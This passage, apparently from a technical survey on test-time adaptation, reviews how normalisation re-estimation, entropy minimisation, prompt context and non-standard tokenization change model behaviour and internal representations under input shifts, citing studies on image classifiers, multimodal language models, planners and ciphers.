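as it did before the shift. A uniform change in contrast has this effect on the first layer, except near the edges of the image. Random noise doesn't. If the noise is independent of the signal and has the same variance, re-estimation gives the channel the right mean and standard deviation, but its activity still has a correlation of only 0.71 with the clean activity.

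Kim, Han and Hwang (2025), in *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that adapting normalisation layers matches the overall distribution of activity but does not account for shifts that affect classes differently. For example, suppose the data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a channel's activity is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If a shift reverses the signs, the mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 1, so re-estimating them changes nothing.

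The batch also has to be representative. If it contains mostly dogs, the layer subtracts part of what distinguishes dogs from cats. *LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adapts to a single image at a time, so it mixes the image's statistics with the stored ones instead of replacing them. On CIFAR-10, adapting only the shallow half of a network did almost as well as adapting all of it, which is consistent with the evidence on early layers from retraining. On ImageNet, adapting the shallow half kept a little over half of the gain from adapting the whole network.

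NEO, the method of Murphy and colleagues, applies the same idea just before the last layer, where it subtracts the average activity but doesn't rescale it. To see how much such a correction could achieve, they divided the change in each noisy photograph's representation into a part shared by all photographs, a part shared by its class and a part specific to that photograph. Removing the true shared part raised the average cosine similarity with the clean representation to 0.51, barely more than NEO's 0.49, and removing the class part as well raised it to 0.64. Neither correction is possible in deployment, because both require the clean photographs and the second also requires the labels. Even after both parts were removed, a considerable difference specific to each photograph remained.

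### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, combined re-estimation with a small amount of training. Their method, also called Tent, adjusts the scales *γ* and offsets *β*, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to reduce the entropy of its predictions. If the network assigns probability *p*ᶜ to class *c*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᶜ log *p*ᶜ.

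For each batch, Tent re-estimates *μ* and *σ* layer by layer, makes its predictions, and then adjusts *γ* and *β* slightly to lower the average entropy of those predictions. The new values take effect from the next batch. More confident predictions have lower entropy. For example, a prediction of 70% cat and 30% dog has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33.

Lowering the entropy for a single image only strengthens the leading class, right or wrong, but it can correct mistakes when many images share the same scales and offsets. Suppose a network gives each image one score *s*, and the probability of "cat" is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), so a positive score means cat. After a corruption, two cats score 2 and −0.2, and a dog scores −4, so only the second cat is misclassified.

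Suppose adaptation changes only a single offset, which is added to all three scores. Each small step moves the offset in proportion to the sum of *sp*(1 − *p*) over the images. At first, the first cat contributes 0.21 to this sum, the second −0.05 and the dog −0.07, so the offset rises. It settles at about 2.7, where the scores are 4.7, 2.5 and −1.3 and all three images are classified correctly. On its own, the misclassified cat would have lowered the offset and stayed misclassified.

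On the most severe corruptions of the real images in CIFAR-10, re-estimating the means and standard deviations alone lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent lowered it to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, re-estimation lowered the error rate from 67.2% to 42.6%, and Tent lowered it to 37.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from re-estimation, which is one reason to evaluate the two procedures separately, as *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) does.

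Re-estimation and Tent also changed the network's activity in different ways. Wang and colleagues plotted the distribution of activity for noisy CIFAR-100 images under each method, along with the distributions for clean images and for a network adapted with the true labels. Re-estimation moved the activity closer to that for clean images, while Tent moved it further from the clean activity and closer to that of the label-adapted network.

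If this holds generally, Tent recovers accuracy without restoring the old representation in these layers. The normalisation layers after them change too, so the result looks more like a reorganised representation. However, the comparison uses plots of distributions rather than matched pairs of images.

Low entropy does not guarantee accuracy. When Wang and colleagues adapted a handwritten-digit classifier to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Small batches are also a problem. Kim and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that had an error rate of 43.5% without adaptation. With batches of 16 images, re-estimation lowered it to 30.9% and Tent lowered it to 23.1%. With batches of two, re-estimation still lowered it to 32.9%, but Tent raised it to 82.6%.

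Networks with almost the same entropy can also differ in accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran a related method on images with zoom blur, changing only the random seed. Two runs ended with different weights, with entropies of 0.247 and 0.241 and accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%. As in the theory of two-layer networks, many settings of the weights satisfy the training objective, but here they don't all produce the same outputs.

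### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Later work on why this method succeeds and fails builds on *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the usual explanation that confident predictions tend to be correct, so a network gains by becoming more confident about them. If so, most of the gain should come from images that the network already classifies correctly.

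To test this, they adapted a classifier to ImageNet photographs with moderate noise and measured its accuracy on separate noisy photographs. With all the adaptation images, accuracy rose by 12.38 percentage points. They then left out every image the network had initially classified correctly, about 45% of the set, and accuracy still rose by 10.50 points. Even when they left out every image whose true label was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

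The example with one offset would not predict this, because the misclassified cat in that example is harmful on its own. In a real network, images can evidently help even when their predicted labels are wrong. Perhaps the network gives the same wrong label to many images of one kind, and the features that group them are useful for other images too.

Press and colleagues then tracked ResNet-50's representation over 50,000 Tent updates, using only 16 classes. At intervals, they grouped the test images into 16 clusters by their activity, without using labels, and computed a silhouette score and a shift distance. The silhouette score is high when images lie close to others in their own cluster and far from neighbouring clusters. To compute the shift distance, they paired each cluster with the average activity of a class of clean images, choosing the pairs that minimised the total distance, and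 averaged the distances.

On almost every set of corrupted images, accuracy rose and then fell. The clusters became tighter in both periods in more than 98% of cases. While accuracy was rising, the shift distance hardly changed and sometimes shrank. Larger gains in accuracy during this period went with larger gains in the silhouette score (correlation 0.70). While accuracy was falling, the clusters moved away from the clean classes, and the further they moved, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.79).

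Adaptation therefore works as long as the tightening clusters stay near the positions the old last layer was trained on. Meeting this condition does not mean the representation is restored, because the shift distance compares only averages. A cluster could even sit close to the average of the wrong class. The small change in shift distance during the successful period suggests that most of the gain came from tighter clusters rather than from clusters moving closer to the clean ones.

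The plots by Wang and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since they show Tent moving activity away from the clean reference as accuracy improves. But the two studies measured different things. Activity in individual channels can change a great deal while the clusters reaching the last layer stay near their old positions.

Press and colleagues also estimated a network's original accuracy without labels by counting how many of its predictions on 1,000 test images changed during adaptation, giving more weight to those where the network had been confident. If a network represents the images badly at first, adaptation has to rearrange the representations more, so more predictions change. Across 23 datasets, the average error of the estimate was 5.75 percentage points.

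### Classes that merge before adaptation begins

Whether tightening the clusters helps depends on how the corruption has changed them. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the network's activity for each corrupted ImageNet photograph and the last layer's weights for each class, after scaling both to length 1. When a photograph was misclassified, its activity was far from the weights for its true class and close to those for a wrong one. This is partly true by definition, because the network picks the class whose weights best match the activity. But the gap also widened as the corruption became more severe, so adaptation had more to correct.

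In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) found that corruption also pushes classes closer together in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written descriptions. As corruption grew more severe, the representations of images became more alike, both within and between classes. Across 76 conditions, the variance between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

They explain this with a simplified model of two classes. CLIP scales every representation to length 1, so any signal from the corruption leaves less room for the rest. In the model, the variance between classes is

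*m*/(*m* + *r* + *s*²*c*),

where *m* is the strength of the features that distinguish the classes, *r* that of irrelevant features such as the background, *c* that of the corruption's own pattern and noise, and *s* its severity. If *m*, *r* and *c* are all 1, the variance falls from 0.50 without corruption to 0.33 at a severity of 1 and 0.17 at a severity of 2. Their method uses the model's own guesses as provisional labels and adjusts the normalisation layers to spread the guessed classes apart. This raised accuracy on several benchmarks, which makes it more likely that the loss of variance causes errors and doesn't just accompany them.

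If classes have already merged, increasing confidence can make matters worse. In the example with one offset, suppose the corruption had lowered every score by a further 2.5, to −0.5, −2.7 and −6.5. The network now labels all three images as dogs. Every term in the sum is negative, so the offset falls at each step and the network becomes more confident that every image is a dog. Re-estimating the mean first would have prevented this, because subtracting the average score of −3.2 gives 2.7, 0.5 and −3.3, all on the correct side of zero.

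Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that adaptation fails this way in practice. They used a version of ResNet-50 that normalises each image separately, so it has no batch average to re-estimate. The table shows how often the model predicted one of the classes before and after they minimised entropy.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
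|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The network for the tissue images was trained on images from a different hospital. Adaptation corrected most of its bias when it predicted somewhat too few tumours, but when it predicted far too few, adaptation eliminated the remaining tumour predictions. A quarter of the photographs were already classified as geysers before the first update. Nielen and colleagues suggest this happened because fog makes many scenes look like geysers to the network.

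Press and colleagues described clusters that form correctly and later drift away. In Nielen and colleagues' cases, the clusters contain more than one true class from the start, and tightening them pulls those classes closer together. The direct evidence for merging comes from two-dimensional maps of the activity, which can distort distances. But neither the predicted shares in the table nor the success of the remedy depends on those maps.

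The remedy is to give less weight to images that the network assigns to classes it predicts too often. The method divides each image's entropy by *KP*, where *K* is the number of classes and *P* is the share of recent predictions that went to the image's predicted class. In the fog example, a photograph that the network labels "geyser" starts with a weight of about 0.004, compared with 1 for a photograph assigned to a class that receives one prediction in a thousand. For the tissue images, average accuracy over all pairs of hospitals was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the new weights.

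The method assumes that the true classes are roughly balanced. When Nielen and colleagues gave a vision transformer ImageNet photographs in a heavily unbalanced order, Tent reached 53.0% accuracy, while the new weights reached 42.2% with the standard setting and 56.2% with a longer running average. Other safeguards make similar assumptions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one that makes individual predictions more confident while keeping the average prediction over a batch spread across the classes.

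### When a repaired average leaves the answers wrong

Image classifiers usually reduce a picture to one list of numbers before labeling it, whereas a multimodal language model, which answers questions about images, keeps a separate list for each patch of the picture. A vision encoder produces these lists, a small network called a projector converts them into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them together with the question.

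Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tried to correct this activity in three open models. They used 765 multiple-choice questions about real scenes and applied 15 corruptions at full strength. At several layers, they changed each number *x* in the activity to

*T*(*x*) = *μ*₀ + (*σ*₀/*σ*₁)(*x* − *μ*₁),

where *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are its mean and standard deviation on clean images, and *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are those on the corrupted images received so far. They kept separate values for each patch position. The results below are averages over the corruptions, using a version that corrects a layer more strongly when its statistics have moved further from normal.

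| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images | Gain from matching, in points | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 62.5% | 54.4% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6% | 53.3% | 1.1 | 9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 69.4% | 59.0% | 1.6 | 15% |

Without the variable strength, the correction lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.7 points. The main exception to these poor results was reduced contrast, where the correction recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in two of the models. This might be expected, since a change of contrast affects the whole image in much the same way. The correction did not help with images damaged by heavy JPEG compression.

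A separate experiment at the projector's output shows that a probe could overstate how much a correction helps the models' answers. Piórczyński and colleagues averaged the activity over all the patches in each image and trained a linear probe on clean images to distinguish five kinds of scene, such as an open road or a night drive. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% on clean images to 57.6% on corrupted ones, and matching the statistics of the averaged activity raised it to 84.0%. Applying a correction of the same form to every patch at the same place recovered between −4% and 4% of the accuracy the models' answers had lost.

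The two tests differ in difficulty as well, because recognising a kind of scene takes less detail than answering a question about it. But the structure of the damage also accounts for much of the gap. For patch *t* of image *i*, let *δ*ᵢₜ be the change in activity caused by the corruption. With *N* images of *T* patches each, the total squared change splits exactly into four parts:

Σ‖*δ*ᵢₜ‖² = *NT*‖*μ*‖² + *N* Σ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*‖² + *T* Σ‖*m*ᵢ − *μ*‖² + Σ‖*δ*ᵢₜ − *μ*ₜ − *m*ᵢ + *μ*‖².

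*μ* is the average change over all images and patch positions, *μ*ₜ is the average change at one patch position, and *m*ᵢ is the average change within one image. Subtracting the same list of numbers from the activity everywhere can remove only the first part. Subtracting a different list at each position can also remove the second. The third part varies from image to image, and the last varies from patch to patch within an image.

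For instance, suppose two images each have two patches, with one number per patch. The corruption changes the first image's patches by 5 and −3, and the second image's by −3 and 5. Both images change by 1 on average, so subtracting 1 from every patch restores their averages. But each patch is still off by 4 in one direction or the other, and the total squared change has fallen only from 68 to 64.

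The real models showed the same pattern. At every layer that Piórczyński and colleagues examined, most of the change varied from patch to patch. After they averaged over patches, the shared part made up most of the change at almost every layer. This explains why methods like NEO can help an image classifier, which uses a single summary of the image, while a similar correction does little for a language model that takes every patch as input.

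A more flexible correction, a small network trained on pairs of clean and corrupted patches, recovered at most a quarter of the loss, even though no method could have such pairs in deployment. The network received one patch at a time, so it couldn't use the rest of the image to work out what was missing. But moving each patch's activity in Qwen towards its own clean value raised accuracy steadily, and accuracy reached its normal level once the representation was fully restored.

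Adapting by increasing confidence looks unpromising for these models too. Under noise, Qwen's confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An answer such as "A" also means something different in each question, so there is no fixed class whose predictions adaptation could make more confident. The experiments cover only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and one set of questions, and don't rule out a method that restores each patch using the rest of its image.

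### A planner that improves by aiming elsewhere

Conversely, behaviour can improve much more than the internal model behind it. In *GOALPOST*, Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied software that plans how to push an object to a target position. It uses a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of a series of actions. An encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into lists of numbers. The planner generates 200 series of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and favours those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It refines these series several times, carries out the first few actions and plans again.

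After each round of actions, the adaptation method compares the model's recent predictions with what happened and adjusts part of the predictor to reduce the error. The encoder stays fixed, so each image keeps the same representation. In the main test, adaptation raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.6%. The natural explanation is that the adapted model better predicts how different actions lead to different outcomes.

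Zou and colleagues tested this by splitting the effect of adaptation into two parts. For each proposed action sequence *a*, they subtracted the original model's prediction from the adapted model's to get the change Δ(*a*). The shared shift *δ* is the average of Δ(*a*) over 64 proposals, and the remainder is Δ(*a*) − *δ*. They recalculated both parts each time the planner made a new plan. They then ran the planner with the shared shift added to the original model's predictions, and again with it subtracted from the adapted model's predictions.

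| Predictions used by the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.1% |
| Adapted model | 59.6% |
| Original model with the shift added | 58.0% |
| Adapted model with the shift removed | 33.5% |

Adding the shift recovered 94% of the gain, and removing it eliminated the gain. Only the remainder can change how the predicted outcomes differ from one another, but it didn't help on its own.

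A shift that changes every prediction equally can still affect the choice of action, because the planner measures distance to a goal. If *z* is a predicted outcome, *g* is the goal and *d* is the distance, then

*d*(*z* + *δ*, *g*) = *d*(*z*, *g* − *δ*).

Adding *δ* to every prediction therefore has the same effect as moving the goal by −*δ*. For example, suppose two series of actions have predicted outcomes of 2 and 5 on a line, and the goal is at 4. The planner chooses the second. Adding 2 to both predictions turns them into 4 and 7, so it chooses the first. It would make the same choice with the original predictions if the goal were at 2.

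The direction of the shift mattered. Random shifts of the same size produced no detectable gain, and reversing the shift lowered success to 10.7 points below the original model's. Shifts taken from other attempts with the same object gave about a third of the gain. The remainder was large enough to matter, since it altered the planner's comparisons between proposals almost as much as the shift did.

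On the PushObj task, adaptation seems to correct a consistent error in the model's predictions. It reduced the error common to all the planner's proposals by 22.3%, but the error that varied between them by only 3.0%. Adding the average of the recent errors to the original model's predictions, without changing any weights, recovered 78% of the gain from adaptation. The gains were also larger for two objects that appeared in the training data than for two new ones, so adjusting to unfamiliar objects can't be the main explanation.

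Input shifts gave less certain results. Adaptation helped by 11 to 13 points when Zou and colleagues blurred the camera images, darkened them or turned the pusher red. Adding the shared shift recovered 82% of the gain for blur, 74% for darkening and 122% for the red pusher, where it did better than full adaptation. Removing the shared shift left no clear gain for the red pusher. For blur and darkening, the tests were too imprecise to show whether what remained after removing it also contributed.

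Adding the shift helped in all 32 settings with a gain of at least 5 points, which covered three world models. Removing it eliminated most of the gain in 18 settings and left a clear part of it in five. The results in eight others were too imprecise to classify, and separate runs disagreed in the remaining one.

Four of the five settings where the remainder clearly helped used a different training objective, which accounts for the planner's costs as well as prediction errors. With one world model under this objective, adding the shift recovered 105% of a 9.1-point gain, but removing it still left a gain of 9.4 points. The shift and the remainder were each enough alone, so the improvement didn't depend on the shift.

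Behaviour and prediction diverged most clearly when Zou and colleagues made each update four times larger. The model's one-step prediction error on recorded actions it hadn't trained on rose by between 29% and 106%, depending on the object, and it became worse at ranking the planner's proposals. Yet the gain in success grew to 29.9 points, and the shared shift still accounted for 96% of that gain.

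Better behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the internal model has improved. In the multimodal models, repairing a summary of the activity was also weak evidence that behaviour had improved. The misleading result came from an average in both cases. Correcting the average of its predictions was enough for the planner, because it only had to choose a good action. The language models needed the details of individual patches, and these were still damaged after the average was corrected.

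## Adaptation with fixed weights: altered inputs handled within the prompt

When a language model adapts to altered text within a prompt, its weights and stored statistics stay the same. The fixed weights include the embedding table, so any adaptation has to happen in the layers after it.

Attention lets a network with fixed weights adapt to altered inputs within the prompt. At each layer, a token can draw on the tokens before it, so the same word can produce different activity after a page of examples than it would on its own. Later layers can also compensate for an altered input without examples. If a word is split into single letters, attention can combine them, and a later layer can then produce activity close to what the whole word would have produced.

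Fixed weights make the experiment unusually clean, because researchers don't have to account for drift and removing the examples returns the model exactly to its starting point. To look for an aftereffect, they would therefore have to switch back to normal text partway through a prompt.

Fixed weights also limit what such experiments can show about learning. Training can adapt a model to a shuffled vocabulary by changing the embedding table, but a prompt leaves the table unchanged and the model has to work around it. How a model adapts within a prompt therefore doesn't predict how fine-tuning on the same text would change it. The examples in the prompt may also bring out an ability the model already had rather than teach it a new one.

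### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed that a prompt can rearrange a model's representations of familiar words. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid and made a long list by stepping repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B saw only the list and had to predict the next word. Its accuracy was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours. The experiment tests how far activity can change while the weights stay fixed, but it isn't an input shift, since the words take on new roles and there is no earlier correct answer to preserve.

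For each word, the researchers averaged the activity over its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the model had read enough of the list, the plot for layer 26 resembled the grid. When the researchers arranged the words in a ring instead, layer 6 still placed "apple" near "orange", as ordinary usage would suggest, but layer 26 placed them on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

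They measured the match by its Dirichlet energy,

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the average activity for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make predictions.

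The new arrangement sometimes appeared alongside the old one. Llama already represents the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. When the list linked the days in a different order, the calendar ring stayed in the two main directions of variation and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context the model still followed the new order well, so it could produce the right outputs while keeping the old representation.

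### Does the model use the grid?

The model could also predict the next word by copying. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the model's accuracy to a known mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. In these lists, the next word is always a neighbour of the current one on the grid, so copying gives a valid answer without knowledge of the grid.

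The mechanism needs two kinds of attention head, the units that perform attention within a layer. Previous-token heads pass information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads sharply lowered accuracy but left the grid pattern in place. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy and also broke up the pattern. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random did little harm. Since the pattern can survive a sharp loss of accuracy, it is not enough on its own to produce the right answers.

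A small example shows how the pattern could be a by-product of previous-token heads. Suppose "apple" and "bird" stand above "milk" and "sand" on a 2 × 2 grid, and the model represents the four words as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every pair has a squared distance of 2. If the previous word's vector is added to each occurrence of a word, the average for "apple" becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and the average for "bird" becomes (0.5, 1, 0, 0.5). The squared distance between neighbours falls to 1, while diagonal pairs stay at 2. The averages now reflect the grid, though the model has only added information about the previous word. This account is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the list and the grid becomes visible only much later.

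Park and colleagues had considered copying too. They compared the model's accuracy with that of a perfect copier, which would succeed whenever the current word had already occurred. The curves didn't match, but the model could still be copying imperfectly.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found evidence that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed lists from two competing arrangements and found that the model's activity could encode both at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Patching late-layer activity from one run into another almost completely transferred the model's preference between the arrangements. They concluded that the model copies and infers structure in parallel. However, late layers may already contain the chosen next word, so this patching result is weak evidence that the model uses a map to choose it.

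### When the answer comes later or the task is new

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use these representations for anything else. They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or line and gave lists of them to four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They divided the Dirichlet energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, so that shrinking every distance equally would not lower the result. They also measured distance correlation, which is the correlation between two words' distance in the model's activity and the number of steps between them in the arrangement.

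By both measures, the activity came to reflect the arrangement as the lists grew longer. But neither measure can be used to tell a useful map from a by-product. In the 2 × 2 example, adding a trace of the previous word lowers the normalised energy from 0.67 to 0.50 and gives a perfect distance correlation of 1.

The researchers then compared two prompt formats. In the prefilled format, the list formed the beginning of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction format, the list was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, which put a few formatting tokens between the list and the answer. The models reliably gave a valid word in the prefilled format but struggled in the instruction format. The measures of the representation were about equally good in both formats, and if anything slightly better in the instruction format, so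 a worse representation can't explain the difference. Longer lists didn't help. The result would fit a copying mechanism that works best when the word to look up is the last token in the prompt.

In a harder task, the list came before examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid they were right about 40% of the time, whether the rule moved one step or two. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. Picking a neighbour never works for the two-step rule, but the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so guessing among the three words left would also be right a third of the time.

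Some models scored above 75% on the same grid when Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates, so learning rules from examples wasn't the models' main difficulty. The models' activity also reflected the grid less faithfully when the words appeared in the examples than in the list, so the representation had partly faded by the time the task required it.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. Some did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the grid explicitly. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without writing out its reasoning. Newer models may do better on grids, but these results show that activity can reflect a structure that the model can't readily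 use.

### Reversible and irreversible ciphers

A cipher is closer to an input shift, because each text keeps its correct answer. Fang and colleagues replaced words either by a fixed scheme, which forms a reversible cipher, or at random, which forms an irreversible one. Where possible, they chose examples that contained the replaced words from the test item, to give the model a chance to learn the replacements. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with the reversible cipher than with the irreversible one, with 20 examples in the prompt.

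| Task and share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: positive or negative text, 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon: positive or negative review, 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag: choosing an ending, 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande: resolving a pronoun, 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gains were mostly small, and no larger in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. They also don't show that a model recovers the original words. If "today" replaces "love", the examples can teach the model that "today" is a sign of a positive review, without any link to "love". The model would then have changed its readout without restoring the original representation. This shortcut is less useful for choosing an ending or resolving a pronoun. Most of the gains on those tasks were close to zero, but that could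 also be because the cipher replaced fewer words in them. Qwen's gain of 9.5 points on HellaSwag is the hardest to explain by the shortcut.

Fang and colleagues applied Llama's final output layer to the activity of its earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. Just before each coded word, they compared how highly the model ranked the original word and its replacement. As the model processed more of the reversible cipher, its deeper layers came to favour the replacement. There was no such trend with random replacements.

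Fang and colleagues describe this evidence as weak. It shows that the model expects the coded word, but not that the model decodes it. Repetition might also produce the trend, because the same replacement recurs under the reversible cipher but not under the random one.

Changing the letters impairs a model's performance much more. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) applied reversible letter ciphers to ten languages and presented the results to GPT-5.1 as new languages. Without further help, the model's translations were unrelated to the text. The researchers then added word meanings, three translated examples and increasingly detailed grammatical information to the prompt.

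Translation into English improved with more material, but even with all of it, only 11.9% of outputs scored better than the worst possible mark on a scale that penalises errors. For translation from English into the coded languages, the figure was 1%. A nearly complete dictionary considerably improved translation into English, though the results were still far worse than for the original languages. Since the prompt supplied word meanings and there was no control with an irreversible code, the improvement doesn't show how much of the code the model worked out for itself.

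Fixed weights can decipher text very well if training has prepared them for it. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained a 150-million-parameter model that gave each character a new random embedding in every passage. The model could never rely on what a symbol usually meant and had to work it out from the surrounding text. The ideal prediction in this situation is

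*p*′(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(π⁻¹(*y*)|π⁻¹(*x*)) *P*(π|*x*),

where *x* is the text so far, *y* is the next symbol, and π is a possible key. The formula deciphers the text with every key, predicts the next symbol each time, and weights the predictions by how probable each key is.

After about 500 characters, the model's perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each character. The researchers also trained a small probe on the frozen model's final layer to name the original letters, and by the end of a passage it recovered the key with 99.6% precision. So the layer's activity contained the original letters, although a probe alone can't show that the model used them. Ordinary language models don't have this model's training, which may be why they gain so much less from a reversible cipher.

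### The same text in unusual tokens

Researchers can also change the tokens a model receives without changing the text. A tokenizer normally splits a word in one fixed way, but the vocabulary usually allows others, so "cat" could also be split into "c" and "at". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average when the text was split at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

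The models needed no examples of the new splitting, so they were using abilities learned in training. The new splitting sometimes improved accuracy. Llama's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and grouping them from the right instead raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Models without instruction tuning couldn't fluently continue text split into unusual tokens. They produced words like "haviin", sometimes in sentences that were still relevant to the question. Yet they could read the text. When Zheng and colleagues asked the base Llama model to repeat single words split in unusual ways, it succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions were close to chance at telling a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a misspelling. The base model apparently took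 the text to be misspelled and imitated the mistakes.

Further experiments supported this explanation. Instruction tuning made a small Llama model robust as long as a template marked the instruction and the response as separate turns. Without the template, the share of correctly spelled words in its output fell from 79% to 7%. Instruction tuning evidently helped mainly by changing how the model responded, since it could already recognise the words.

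*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the usual word tokens inside models that were reading single characters. At each layer, the researchers compared the activity at every character with the model's token embeddings and listed the five best-matching tokens. The recovery score is the share of the text's usual tokens that appeared anywhere in these lists. The table gives the ranges of this score over four sets of questions.

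| Model | Accuracy lost with single characters, in points | Highest recovery score at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51% to 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56% to 71% |

The highest score did not predict robustness well, since Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. How early in the network the tokens are recovered may matter more. Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovered only about a quarter there and most of the rest in much later layers.

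To test whether the models used the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them from the activity. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the activity *h* at each of a word's characters with *h* − ⟨*h*, *w*⟩*w*, where *w* is the word's direction in the output layer. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers but hardly changed when they started late. Blocking attention between the characters of the same word in the first five layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. In these models, later layers correct part of what the earlier ones received, and the answer depends on that correction. This is evidence of partial restoration, because a word can be among the five best matches while the rest of the activity still differs from normal.

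*TokDrift* (2025) directly compared the activity produced by computer code before and after a rewrite that changed its tokens but kept its meaning. The activity was usually most similar in the middle layers and less similar again at the output layer. Without a comparison between unrelated pieces of code, it is hard to tell how much of the middle-layer similarity comes from shared meaning.

The recovery is also less complete outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026). On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its normal performance when the text was split randomly and 41.0% when it was split into single characters. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and 16.1%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% and 20.9%. Unusual splitting usually makes the input longer, but most of the loss remained when Ghosh and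 Jyothi used only alternative splits of nearly the same length as the normal one.

Activity in the final layer had not fully recovered either. Ghosh and Jyothi used the last token's activity in that layer to find each sentence's translation in another language, and this worked less well with unusual tokens. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English questions split in up to 30 ways. Averaged over all the languages, its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.2% with single characters and about as much with normal tokens, from 78.3% to 81.8%. The fine-tuning improved the model's performance on the task but didn't make it noticeably less sensitive to how the text was split.

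## Fine-tuning studies where behaviour changes and the representation remains

Fine-tuning can change a network's output for an input long before it changes how the network represents that input. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed the task or narrowed the training data rather than altering the inputs. It is still relevant to input shifts, because a network that has adapted to altered inputs may keep much of its earlier processing of the original inputs, even if its outputs no longer show it.

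### Wrappers over old abilities

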